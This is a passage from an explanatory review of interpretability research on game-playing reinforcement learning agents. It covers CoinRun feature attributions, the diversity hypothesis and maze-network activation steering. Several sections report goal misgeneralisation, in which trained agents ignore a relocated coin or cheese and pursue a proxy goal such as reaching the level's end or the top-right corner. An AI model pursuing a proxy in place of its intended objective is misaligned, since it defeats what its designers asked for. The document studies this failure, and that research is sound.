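The researchers showed the patches of real frames that activated each direction most. They ran a few thousand frames through the network, applied NMF to the activations and picked the strongest positions, with a limit on how many could come from the same place on the screen. They labelled 16 directions by hand. Some labels were specific, such as "coin", "step" and "left edge of box". Others were mixed, such as "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" and "velocity info or left edge of screen", and one label ended in a question mark.

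*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) provides independent support for preferring real examples. Zimmermann and colleagues showed people images that a unit in an image classifier responded to strongly or weakly, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it more. Real photographs helped people more than synthesised images in all seven of the nine networks where both were tested. With real photographs, people were right about 80% of the time, against 50% for guessing. But the two new photographs were extreme cases, and accuracy dropped sharply when less extreme ones were used, so people who have seen a unit's strongest examples know little about its moderate responses.

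Position matters far more in CoinRun than in photographs. The velocity squares always appear in the top left corner, so the network can use one channel to detect velocity there and something unrelated elsewhere. The dense layers can distinguish the two uses by position. A list of the examples that activate the channel most strongly across all positions could easily show only one of them.

The researchers therefore made a second version that shows, for each position, the frame with the strongest activation there. For the coin detector, this revealed white squares in the top left corner. The same direction also responds to the agent running right at full speed. Most of the left half of the picture was empty, because coins never appear there in ordinary play. The examples show how the detector responds to coins on the right of the screen, but provide no evidence about how it would respond to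 a coin on the left.

### Why the agent failed

The fully trained agent failed about 1 level in 200. When the researchers stepped through some of these failures with the coloured maps, they could usually find the cause. They give three examples, which they describe as cherry-picked:

- An enemy moved in front of a buzzsaw while the agent was in the air. The agent drifted too far right, and when the buzzsaw reappeared it was too late to steer away.
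- The agent pressed "down" to delay a jump. It was standing on a box, where "down" also means stepping off, and it landed on an enemy.
- The platform the agent was jumping towards moved out of view below the screen, and the agent did not go far enough to land on it.

In the first and third cases, the agent could no longer see an important object and had no memory of it. An unlikely action, drawn by chance, often contributed too. These accounts fit the frames, but the researchers did not replay the levels with the buzzsaw visible or with a different action, so the accounts remain plausible explanations of single events.

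### Coins and buzzsaws that were not there

To find mistakes that did not end in failure, the researchers looked for sudden errors in the value estimate. They used a measure from training called generalised advantage estimation:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^k \delta_{t+k}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\gamma$ is 0.999 and $\lambda$ is 0.95. The term $\delta_t$ compares the estimated value before an action with the reward and estimated value after it. If the estimate jumps to 0.98 for one frame and then returns to 0.95, the action on that frame gets $\delta = 0.999 \times 0.95 - 0.98 \approx -0.03$, as though it had made the agent's position worse. A large positive or negative $\delta_t$ means that something unexpected happened or that the estimate was wrong.

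This search turned up two "hallucinations", in which the network detected an object that was not in the frame. In one, the value rose from 95% to 98% for one step because the coin detector responded to a curved, yellow-brown shape in the background that happened to be next to a wall. In the other, the value fell from 94% to 85% for one step because the network detected the agent, grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background, as a buzzsaw. The frame also contained a real buzzsaw, but the attribution to the agent was larger. Both errors were too brief to affect the agent's behaviour.

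These cases are more convincing than a bright patch over a real coin would be, because the frame visibly contains no coin and the attribution correctly located something that looks a little like one. Repainting the background shape and checking that the value stayed at 95% would have confirmed the explanation. The cases also show that a detector with an accurate label can still be wrong on a new frame. "Coin" describes what the direction responds to on most frames from play, but a rare combination of background and wall can produce the same response.

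### Blinding the agent

To test the labels quantitatively, the researchers removed individual detectors from the network. Let $v$ be the NMF direction for buzzsaws, a list of 32 numbers with one per channel. The matrix

$$P = I - \frac{vv^{\mathsf{T}}}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

is a projection. Multiplying a list of activations by $P$ removes the part that lies along $v$ and leaves everything at right angles to $v$ unchanged. The next layer's filters contain, at each of their 25 positions, a matrix of weights linking 32 input channels to 32 output channels. The researchers multiplied each of these matrices by $P$. The edited layer then behaves as if the buzzsaw direction had been removed from its input, on every frame and at every position. Since $v$ lay close to a single channel, the edit came to roughly the same thing as setting that channel's outgoing weights to zero.

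They tested each network on 10,000 levels and sorted the failures by the object the agent hit:

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

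The first edit made failures at buzzsaws about 34 times as common and barely changed the rest. Failures at enemies moving right, for example, fell from 0.12% to 0.08%, a difference of four levels in 10,000. The second edit made failures at enemies moving left about 29 times as common. It also raised failures at enemies moving right from 12 levels to 97, possibly because enemies can turn round, although the removed direction may also have helped the agent notice enemies in general.

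These results connect the detectors to behaviour. The attributions alone could not do this because they concern the value estimate, which the agent does not use to choose actions. The edit changed a layer that the policy and value function share, and the agent then ran into the objects named in the labels. The researchers needed the earlier analysis to choose the right weights. Failure rates are a coarse measure, however, and would not show side effects such as slower play.

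When buzzsaws were invisible, the original agent failed at them in 32.20% of levels (last row), up from 0.37% when it could see them. The edit produced about 39% of that increase. When the researchers repeated the procedure to remove more directions, they reached about 50% before the agent's other abilities suffered. The network evidently has other ways to detect buzzsaws. One candidate is the direction labelled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform", which the agent might also need for platforms.

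Leaving detectors off the list matters most on unfamiliar frames. If the main buzzsaw detector fails to respond to a frame, someone who knew only that detector would predict a collision, but other detectors might still let the agent avoid the buzzsaw. The 10,000 levels are enough to estimate the 12.76% rate for levels from the same generator, with a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, but not to predict on which levels the remaining detectors suffice.

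### When attributions have the wrong sign

Coins usually had positive scores and enemies negative ones, but in one frame the buzzsaw detector had a positive score at one position and a negative score right next to it.

The researchers' best guess is collinearity, meaning that two quantities vary together so closely that their effects can't be separated. Every level ends with both a coin and a long wall. Suppose the value should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give the right total whenever the coin and wall appear together, so training does little to favor either. In the second case, the wall correctly receives a negative attribution, even though walls are a sign of success.

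The two networks would respond differently to a frame that showed only the wall or only the coin. A wall without a coin would raise the value by 1 point in the first network and lower it by 1 in the second, while a coin without a wall would raise it by 1 in the first and by 3 in the second. An unexpected sign in an attribution may therefore indicate how a network would respond to unfamiliar frames. *200 cop in mi interpreting reinforcement learning*, a list of open research problems, proposes using the tools from the CoinRun study to predict what an agent does when the coin is somewhere else.

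Attributions were strangest on frames where the network's output was extreme. When the network mistook the agent for a buzzsaw, most detectors had large positive and negative scores at once, and the researchers had no good explanation for this. Much of the attribution also lay outside the NMF directions, and they displayed it as a separate "residual". They suggested that the residual arises because NMF gives every frame equal weight, so a few unusual frames hardly influence which directions it finds. This would make the NMF directions least complete on unusual frames, where an explanation would be most useful.

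### The diversity hypothesis

All of these detectors came from the third layer. Earlier layers seemed to contain mostly memorised arrangements of colours, and later ones contained mixtures of objects that the researchers couldn't interpret. They noticed that the game's variety had the same pattern, since the level generator randomises where objects go but always uses the same small set of pictures and the same few rules of movement.

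From this they formed the diversity hypothesis, which is that a network should usually develop interpretable features at any given level of abstraction, such as that of whole objects, if and only if its training examples vary enough at that level. The "only if" part rests on the idea that people can interpret a feature only if it is fairly general. A network that sees little variety can succeed by memorising, so it does not need to learn general features. The "if" part is looser, because variety in something irrelevant to the task need not produce a feature. The researchers claim only that a lack of variety is usually what limits generalisation in practice.

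They tested the idea by training agents on fixed sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, two agents for each size. They measured how many unseen levels each agent completed. Two of the researchers also rated the eight features found in each agent, according to whether a feature consistently picked out the same objects and whether its effect on the value made sense. They did this without being shown the number of levels. The table gives averages over the two agents and, for the ratings, both researchers:

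| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features rated interpretable | Range of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 12.8% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35.0% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 84.7% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 83.8% | 70–96% |

Every agent completed more than 99% of its own training levels. For the agent trained on 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly through each level, as if the agent had memorised how many steps remained, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects.

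The general trend is too large to be noise, but the ratings are crude. For one agent trained on 100 levels, the first researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the second only 8.75%. The researchers also acknowledge that they could partly guess the number of levels from the smoothness of the value graphs, and that they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear, which can exaggerate it. They call the results "primarily illustrative" and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

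Another problem with the rating criteria is that a feature scored badly if it picked out background objects, because these should not matter. But an agent that has memorised its levels may use the background, and an attribution that shows this is accurate. The ratings therefore partly measure whether the agent relies on what a person would consider relevant. This is close to measuring whether it generalises, so some link between the two columns was likely from the start.

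The failed attempts to synthesise images also complicate the hypothesis. Retraining with randomly generated artwork added visual variety but did not improve the synthesised images. The researchers suggest that variety may matter only if the task requires the network to handle it. An agent can ignore new artwork if a few pixels are still enough to identify each object.

### Evidence since 2020

The clearest support for the proposed mechanism comes from far simpler networks. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to compress lists of 10,000 numbers, most of them zero, into as few as two numbers and then reconstruct them. When there were few training examples, the networks stored each one as a separate point, evenly spaced around a circle. When there were many, the networks represented five of the underlying features,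 arranged in a pentagon. Between these extremes, the arrangement was messy and hard to interpret. Two outside researchers, Adam Jermyn and Marius Hobbhahn, reproduced the main pattern.

Jermyn also found that the networks switched to general features once the training data contained each feature roughly ten times. This threshold does not apply directly to CoinRun, where 100 levels were far too few for interpretable features even though they should contain well over ten buzzsaws. The original agent failed at invisible buzzsaws in 32% of levels, so at least that share of levels must contain one. Perhaps an agent needs to see buzzsaws in many different surroundings before recognising them works better than memorising routes. The toy networks also got worse on new data for a while as their training sets grew, whereas the CoinRun agents improved with each increase.

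The evidence from image classifiers is less encouraging. Zimmermann and colleagues found that units were no easier to interpret in networks trained on 400 million images than in those trained on 1 million. The hypothesis could still be true, since a million photographs may already be diverse enough, and the CoinRun ratings also stopped rising after 30,000 levels. But the result suggests that adding data beyond that point won't help. The CoinRun study relied on people's opinions of the features. It would have been better to use Zimmermann and colleagues' method of asking people to predict a feature's response, because those answers can be marked right or wrong. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) found clearer components in more extensively trained classifiers, so the amount of training may matter too.

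Work on game-playing agents gives only indirect evidence about the hypothesis. *Characterizing Interpretable Features of Reinforcement Learning Models* (DuPlessie, 2025) applied sparse autoencoders to agents that play Ms. Pac-Man. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. DuPlessie found some meaningful features, but fewer than such methods find in language models, and many of the autoencoders' features never became active. The hypothesis predicts this, because Ms. Pac-Man has much less variety than the text a language model learns from, but the two kinds of network also differ in many other ways. The follow-up, *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness* (2026), suggests another reason, that a simple game may need only a limited number of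 features.

Pandev (2025), in *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, made saliency maps for five kinds of CoinRun agent. In an agent rewarded for curiosity, the maps gradually concentrated on platform edges and things to collect. All the agents trained on only ten levels, where the hypothesis predicts few interpretable features. The result is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because Pandev judged the maps by eye, did not vary the number of levels and did not test whether the agents relied on the highlighted objects.

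The CoinRun generalisation results also need careful reading. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, measured how well random actions do on games including a later version of CoinRun, where collecting the coin earns 10 points. Random play averaged 3.28 on unseen levels, so it reached the coin about a third of the time. Briefly trained agents averaged 5.72 when they sampled actions from their probabilities but only 3.57 when they always took the most probable action. If random play did similarly well in the original version, a good part of the 63% completion rate of agents trained on 100 levels would require no skill.

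None of the later studies varied the number of training levels and then measured the agent's features again, so the 2020 experiment remains the only direct test among the studies discussed here.

A different approach is to build networks whose features are easier to extract, whatever they trained on. Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, replaced each ReLU in a simplified IMPALA network with the product of two linear filters. For a patch $x$ of the layer's input, any chosen combination of output channels then equals

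$$x^{\mathsf{T}} Q x = \sum_i \lambda_i (f_i \cdot x)^2$$

where the matrix $Q$ comes from the weights alone. Its eigenvectors $f_i$ act as filters, and its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ determine how much each contributes and with which sign. No unit switches on or off, so the same formula holds for every input, including ones from frames nobody has examined. The modified agents matched the ordinary ones on four games, including Maze and Heist. In Maze, keeping only two filters per output channel in all the convolutional layers was enough to preserve performance on 20 test mazes.

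The formula describes one layer at a time. Stacking layers multiplies these expressions together, so the action scores are a far more complicated function of the pixels. Researchers still have to work out what each filter responds to. Oozeer and colleagues did this by comparing mazes with and without cheese at a single position.

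## CoinRun with the coin moved: explanations outside the training levels

The coin detector that researchers found in 2020 had only responded to coins at the end of a level, close to a long wall, because CoinRun put them nowhere else. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) moved the coin, and their agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Koch and colleagues then applied the 2020 attribution tools to the altered levels, so we can compare an explanation before and after a distribution shift and check both against the agent's behavior.

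### Running past the coin

The agents used the standard IMPALA network without memory and trained with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the far right. In the test levels, the coin was at a random place that the agent could reach. An agent could now fail by dying or getting stuck, or by skilfully reaching the end of the level without the coin. The researchers adopted the term goal misgeneralisation for the second failure when they published the study as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). Calling "reach the end" the agent's goal means only that this description predicts its behaviour, and the network need not represent such a goal.

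Koch and colleagues plot how often each failure occurred but do not state the rates. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin at a random position. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a simple program that switched at random between three ways of moving right. The trained agent could avoid monsters and lava, which may explain the whole difference.

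The agent ran past the coin in at most the other 41% of levels, which also include those where it died or got stuck. The 59% doesn't measure how often it pursued the coin either, because an agent running right will hit any coin in its path. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Goal Misgeneralization* by making the coin invisible. Averaged over ten training runs, their agents earned almost the same reward as with a visible coin, so they collected coins mostly by accident.

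Agents missed the coin less often when its position varied a little during training. Koch and colleagues trained agents with the coin placed at random in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. Adam Shimi, a reader of the blog post about the study, observed that 2% was enough to cut the misses to about a third. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position within the last 20% of each training level, and their agents then coped with coins placed anywhere.

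### What raised the value estimate

In the blog post *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr (Koch's username) and Langosco (2021) report applying the 2020 tools. The coin had a positive attribution in ordinary levels but generally none in the altered levels. They also ran the agent from the 2020 study in the altered levels, and it ignored the coin too. Its maps had shown the coin raising the value, but they did not show how the agent would act when the coin was moved.

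The feature directions also changed. In the 2020 study, one direction clearly picked out coins. When jbkjr and Langosco recomputed the directions from play in the altered levels, coins appeared in several of them, sometimes together with buzzsaws or coloured ground. No direction picked out coins regardless of their surroundings. The post calls these results somewhat inconclusive.

A graph of the value estimate during one episode was clearer. The estimate may have risen slightly for the coin, but it rose far more as the agent approached the wall at the far right. One episode is weak evidence, but Koch and colleagues later tested the value function on 950 images and found that the end of the level had a significant effect on the estimate, while the coin did not.

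They also made gradient maps of the value estimate. In both training and altered levels, the end wall had a large attribution, and the coin, enemies and buzzsaws occasionally had one too. The signs were hard to interpret because buzzsaws sometimes appeared to raise the value, so the researchers considered only the size of each attribution. They concluded that the wall seemed more important than the coin, but that the coin might still matter somewhat. They had also divided each map by its own largest attribution, so a coin that looks equally bright on two maps may have affected the value estimate by very different amounts.

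All of this concerns the value function, which doesn't choose the agent's moves. To learn more about the policy, Koch and colleagues made the end wall passable, and the agents went through it all 114 times. This suggests the policy had learned to keep moving right, while the value function had learned to expect reward at the wall. Koch and colleagues had already suspected that moving right was the easier goal to learn because it is such a simple pattern of actions. The test isn't decisive, because nothing in training taught the agents what to do at a wall they could walk through.

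### Fixed and recomputed directions

Jacob Hilton, the 2020 study's first author, raised a problem with the attribution results in the discussion of the post. The researchers had used the altered levels both to choose the directions and to compute the attributions. A coin detector could therefore still exist and affect the value but be left out of the summary because its effect had become too small.

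Suppose the wall, the coin and a buzzsaw each activate a separate channel, at separate positions and equally often. In training levels, their attributions are +5, +3 and −2 percentage points of value. If the summary is limited to two directions, matrix factorisation keeps the two that leave the smallest squared error. Leaving out the coin would add 9 to the error and leaving out the buzzsaw would add 4, so it keeps the wall and the coin. Now suppose that moving the coin reduces its attribution to 0.6. Leaving out the coin would then add only 0.36, so the factorisation keeps the buzzsaw instead. A researcher looking only at the new summary would see no coin detector, although the channel still responds to coins.

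Hilton suggested choosing the directions on ordinary levels and keeping them fixed while computing attributions on the altered ones. This would also help to explain a smaller attribution. A channel's attribution is its activation times its average gradient, so in the example it could have fallen to 0.6 in two ways:

| Level | Activation at the coin | Average gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
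| Training | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Altered, coin detected less strongly | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Altered, detection matters less | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

In the second row, the early layers barely detect a coin in unfamiliar surroundings. In the third, they detect it as well as before, but the later layers use the signal less. Hilton expected a mixture of the two. Retraining the later layers might be enough to repair the agent in the third case, but not in the second.

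A fixed coin direction can miss a coin in the middle of a level if the network represents that coin through a different combination of channels. The network will then seem not to have detected it. Comparing fixed with recomputed directions would guard against this mistake. Recomputed directions also need careful interpretation, because their example images show only the strongest responses. Hilton noted that a direction that gives coins a small weight can still have coins in most of its examples.

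He also pointed out that more than the coin's position had changed. The 2020 agent trained on the original CoinRun, while the altered levels came from a later version without the two velocity squares. The missing squares could explain some of the difference in attributions. The 2020 study also released an agent trained on the later version, so researchers could check this.

Other evidence suggests that information about the coin is lost by the end of the network. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained helper policies to decide, at each step, whether a CoinRun agent should act for itself or let an expert agent choose the move. A helper given the screen image called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A helper given only the activations of the agent's second-to-last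 layer called the expert 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. The experiment doesn't establish this, because asking near ledges worked well and the second helper may have gained little from using a faint coin signal. Training a classifier to detect the coin from the same activations would be a more direct test. The finding is compatible with a coin detector in the third layer of the 2020 network, since later layers can discard what earlier ones detect.

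### Whether a training map could have given warning

Let $c$ be 1 if the coin is in view and 0 if not, and let $w$ do the same for the end wall. Here are two possible value functions, in percentage points above some baseline:

$$V_1 = 5w + 3c, \qquad V_2 = 5w + 3c - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c - 2w)$$

The extra unit in $V_2$ switches on only for a coin without a wall, and it then cancels the coin's effect:

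| In view | $V_1$ | $V_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Coin and wall | 8 | 8 |
| Wall only | 5 | 5 |
| Coin only | 3 | 0 |

If the coin and wall always appear together, both functions give the same value on every training frame. When both objects are in view, the gradients are also the same, 3 for the coin and 5 for the wall. Integrated gradients can't distinguish the functions either, because the extra unit stays off along the whole path from zero. The attribution to the coin is correct for both, but a coin on its own raises only $V_1$. Deleting the wall from a training frame would reveal the difference, because it leaves a coin without a wall.

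The gradient maps gave the end wall a large attribution even in training levels, which might have made a researcher suspicious. But an agent that sought the coin could also value the sight of the wall, since it means the coin is near, so a large attribution to the wall would not distinguish that agent from one with the wrong goal. And if the policy had simply learned to move right, no object on the screen would represent its goal, so a heatmap could not highlight it.

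Tests with planted cues give further reason for doubt. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained models to rely on misleading signals and checked whether explanations revealed this. The explanations were ineffective when users didn't know which signal to look for, especially if it was hard to see, like a blurred background. Attribution methods also sometimes indicated that a model relied on a signal it did not use. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, proposes a way to score methods on this task and argues that some may succeed. The wall in CoinRun is easier to notice than a blurred background, but Koch and colleagues knew to compare it with the coin because they had designed the experiment around the two.

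Another way to spot the problem is to use a policy whose rules a person can read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents a case study in a small grid world where the goal was always in the top right corner during training. The policy is a decision tree, so a reader can inspect the rules it applies to every input, whereas a convolutional policy has no comparable list of rules.

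### Levels that separate the goals

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define the levels that matter. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal, here reaching the end, is also optimal for the true goal. Ordinary CoinRun levels are like this. So is a level with the coin in mid-route if the agent can't get past without touching it, which is why moving the coin at random is a rather weak test. The more informative levels change one thing at a time:

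| Change to the level | What it separates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coin away from the path to the right | Seeking the coin from reaching the end | Agents often ran past |
| Invisible coin | Seeing the coin from bumping into it | Nearly the same reward |
| End wall the agent can pass through | Stopping at the wall from moving right | Passed through 114 times out of 114 |

The most useful set of frames for the value function would show the same scene with both objects, with each one alone, and with neither. $V_1$ and $V_2$ differ only on the frame with the coin alone, so a test that just removed the coin would miss the difference.

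Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that good training scores don't rule out a policy that always pursues the proxy. If rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and a fraction $\alpha$ of training levels are distinguishing, some such policy scores within $\alpha$ of the best possible. The gap is at most 0.02 when $\alpha = 0.02$ and zero when $\alpha = 0$.

They propose training the agent against an adversary that picks the levels where its reward falls furthest short of the best achievable. They prove that if a policy's worst-case shortfall is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible, its average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal on any mixture of the specified levels, including levels nobody has looked at. In their experiments, methods based on this idea were more robust than ordinary training but still sometimes produced agents with the wrong goal. A particular training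 run may not meet the proof's condition, and the proof doesn't cover levels outside the specified set.

### A simulator for tracing causes through time

Saliency maps of single frames also don't show how an agent's earlier moves led to its current situation. A gradient can't pass back through the game program, so it can't connect a jump to something the agent did ten frames earlier. A group that included Koch and Langosco tried to get around this by training a neural network to imitate CoinRun. Chiswick, Braun and colleagues present the idea in the slides *Understanding RL agents using generative visualization*. *Saliency as causality*, an article marked as an unfinished draft, also describes it.

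The agent runs inside the simulator with its weights fixed. It chooses an action, the simulator produces the next frame, and gradients can flow back through the whole sequence. The researchers could therefore search for simulated episodes in which the value estimate fell sharply or the agent moved in a chosen way. They could also trace which earlier observations contributed to an action. In one example, the agent jumps over a buzzsaw at the twentieth step, and a map of these contributions highlights the buzzsaw just before the jump.

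To test their labels, the researchers replaced the agent's internal direction for buzzsaws with its direction for boxes, which are safe to land on. The draft reports that the agent then jumped onto buzzsaws much more often. The experiment is promising, but the draft has only a note to add the statistics, so the result is not usable.

The simulator is imperfect even in ordinary play. The researchers had to remove the background images, and simulated episodes sometimes continued after the agent reached the coin. The agent always took its most probable action, so the simulations leave out anything it does only occasionally. If the simulator learned only from levels with the coin at the end, it would have to extrapolate to levels with the coin elsewhere, and an error in a traced cause could come from either the simulator or the agent.

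## A maze-solving network: channels that track the cheese

When CoinRun agents ran past a moved coin, it was unclear whether their networks still detected it. The answer is clearer for the maze solver introduced earlier, because some of its channels track the cheese in many parts of the maze, even though the agent often goes elsewhere. Mini and colleagues found these channels and altered them to test how much they determine the agent's route.

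### Training in one corner

The network is one of fifteen that Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues trained, each on 100,000 mazes. The cheese always lay in the top-right square for the first network, at random within the top-right 2 by 2 block for the second, and so on up to 15 by 15. Networks trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could lie anywhere, but they still used its usual location as a guide unless the region was quite large.

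Mini and colleagues studied the network trained with the 5 by 5 region. After reaching the corner, this agent still had to find the cheese among the free squares there, so training gave it an incentive to learn both to head for the corner and to locate the cheese.

Every maze lies on a 25 by 25 grid. Some mazes are as small as 3 by 3, and walls fill the rest of the grid. The agent starts at the bottom left. The mazes have no loops, so exactly one shortest path joins any two squares. The network receives the whole maze as a 64 by 64 colour image and has no memory.

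The network follows the standard IMPALA design, with 15 convolutional layers arranged in three blocks. Each block has a convolutional layer and a pooling step, followed by two residual blocks. Each residual block computes a correction and adds it to its input.

### The policy at every square

Watching the agent play shows only the squares it happens to visit, and its random choice of moves adds noise. Mini and colleagues instead placed the agent on each free square in turn, ran the network once and drew an arrow with the components

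$$x = P(\text{right}) - P(\text{left}), \qquad y = P(\text{up}) - P(\text{down})$$

If the probabilities are 0.7 for right, 0.1 for left, 0.03 for up, 0.07 for down and 0.1 for staying put, the arrow is (0.6, −0.04) and points almost directly right. The arrows for all the squares form a vector field, which shows where the policy tends to take the agent from anywhere in that maze. The arrows omit some information, since one of zero length could mean that the agent stays put or that it is equally likely to go left and right.

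The researchers had expected the agent to pursue either the cheese or the top-right corner, and had dismissed other outcomes as exceptions. But in several mazes, the arrows in the vector fields led to a dead end well below the corner, so "cheese or corner" only approximately describes the agent's goals.

Such a detour can still count as goal misgeneralisation. Under the definition from Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little reward and its path is more probable under a mixture of policies that each pursue some reward than under a mixture of policies that pursue none. The definition applies even if no one has correctly identified the reward the agent is pursuing.

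### Predicting cheese or corner

In many mazes, the paths to the cheese and to the corner separate at what Mini and colleagues call the decision square. They ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes, then discarded those without a decision square and those with the cheese in the training region. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of the remaining 5,239 mazes, so someone who always guessed "cheese" would be right that often.

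To improve on this guess, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability. They used three distances:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The regression predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of mazes not used to fit it, which removes more than a third of the errors. All three weights were negative, so the agent was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these distances was larger. Most of the improvement came from the cheese's distance to the corner. Accuracy fell to 75.9% without it, while leaving out either of the other two lowered it by less than one percentage point.

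The straight-line distance from the decision square is the most surprising of the three. Because of the walls, it doesn't determine how soon the agent can eat the cheese, so an ideal agent would ignore it. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing the cheese nearby activates the agent's pursuit of it. The evidence for this is thin, because the two distances from the decision square have a correlation of 0.886, which makes their effects hard to separate. In a second batch of 10,000 mazes, dropping the straight-line distance did not reduce accuracy. When the researchers fitted the regression to 13 of the fifteen networks, this distance had a weight of zero in three and a positive weight in one, while the other two distances had negative weights in all 13.

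They had better evidence that the number of steps affected the policy's choice. In an edited maze, they lengthened the path from the decision square to the cheese without changing the straight-line distances, and the policy became far less likely to turn towards the cheese.

Saliency maps were less useful for prediction. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, made maps for a maze network from the same project. In one maze, the map was bright around the cheese, but the agent moved away from it, towards the corner. They wondered whether the corner was a subgoal on the way to the cheese. But when they placed the agent in the corner, it moved down with a probability of about 51% and left, towards the cheese, with a probability of less than 10%. A bright patch could mean that the cheese attracts the agent or that it drives the agent away.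 Erasing the cheese and comparing the action probabilities would have distinguished the two. Each of these tests also used only one maze.

### Eleven channels out of 128

About halfway through the network, the first residual block of the second IMPALA block outputs 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations, or 32,768 activations in all. Channel 55 is positive at the cheese and mostly slightly negative elsewhere. When the researchers moved the cheese, the positive patch moved with it. They looked through all 128 channels and found ten more that behaved similarly.

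Trim and Grayston found no channel in earlier layers that responded specifically to the cheese. But when they grouped the positions in the first layer by their activations across all 64 channels, some groups corresponded to the cheese. The early layers evidently represent the cheese through combinations of channels, which someone inspecting one channel at a time would miss. The other 117 channels in the layer that Mini and colleagues studied could also represent the cheese this way.

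### Swapping activations between mazes

A channel that follows the cheese might also carry information about walls or paths. To test this, Mini and colleagues resampled the eleven channels, replacing their activations with those from a second maze.

If the channels encode only the cheese's location, replacing their activations with those from a second maze should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When the locations differ, the agent should act as if its own cheese had moved. In the 200 mazes mentioned earlier, the most probable action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the locations differed and in 11% when they matched.

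The hypothesis can be true even if the 40% figure is not close to 100%. A fork has few branches, so the new location often lies in the same direction as the old one. Distant cheese may also have little effect, just as in ordinary play. When the substituted activations came from a maze with cheese in the bottom-right corner, the agent usually went to the top right. The 11% figure is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, which predicts zero.

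A check on 30 mazes gave weaker results. Here the researchers averaged the change in action probabilities over every free square and included eleven other channels for comparison:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's location mattered mainly for the cheese-tracking channels. But most of the 1.26% effect remained when the locations matched, so these channels must also carry other information that affects the policy. Mini and colleagues suggest they may have selected channels that strongly influence the policy in general. The average also weights corridor squares and forks equally, although a change in probabilities affects the route far more at a fork.

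### Steering with one activation

The researchers next tried to send the agent to locations they chose. This was the experiment mentioned earlier, in which they set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the position corresponding to the target. The agent often went there instead of to the real cheese. Replacing all the channel's other activations with −0.2 had nearly the same effect, which suggests that the channel's influence comes mainly from the positive patch.

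To measure success, they used the probability that the agent follows the shortest path to a target, adjusted for the path's length:

$$P_{\text{path}} = \left( \prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i) \right)^{1/t}$$

Here $t$ is the number of steps and $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability of the correct move at step $i$. An agent that makes the correct move with probability 0.9 at each step scores 0.9 however long the path is. The researchers removed the cheese from the maze for these tests.

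Editing channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647 over all the squares of 13 by 13 mazes, and editing all eleven channels gave 0.695. But on a ten-step path, a score of 0.647 means the agent has only a 1.3% chance of making every move correctly at the first attempt, and a score of 0.695 means a 2.6% chance. The agent can still arrive after a pause or a wrong turn, so neither the scores nor these percentages measure how often it reaches the target.

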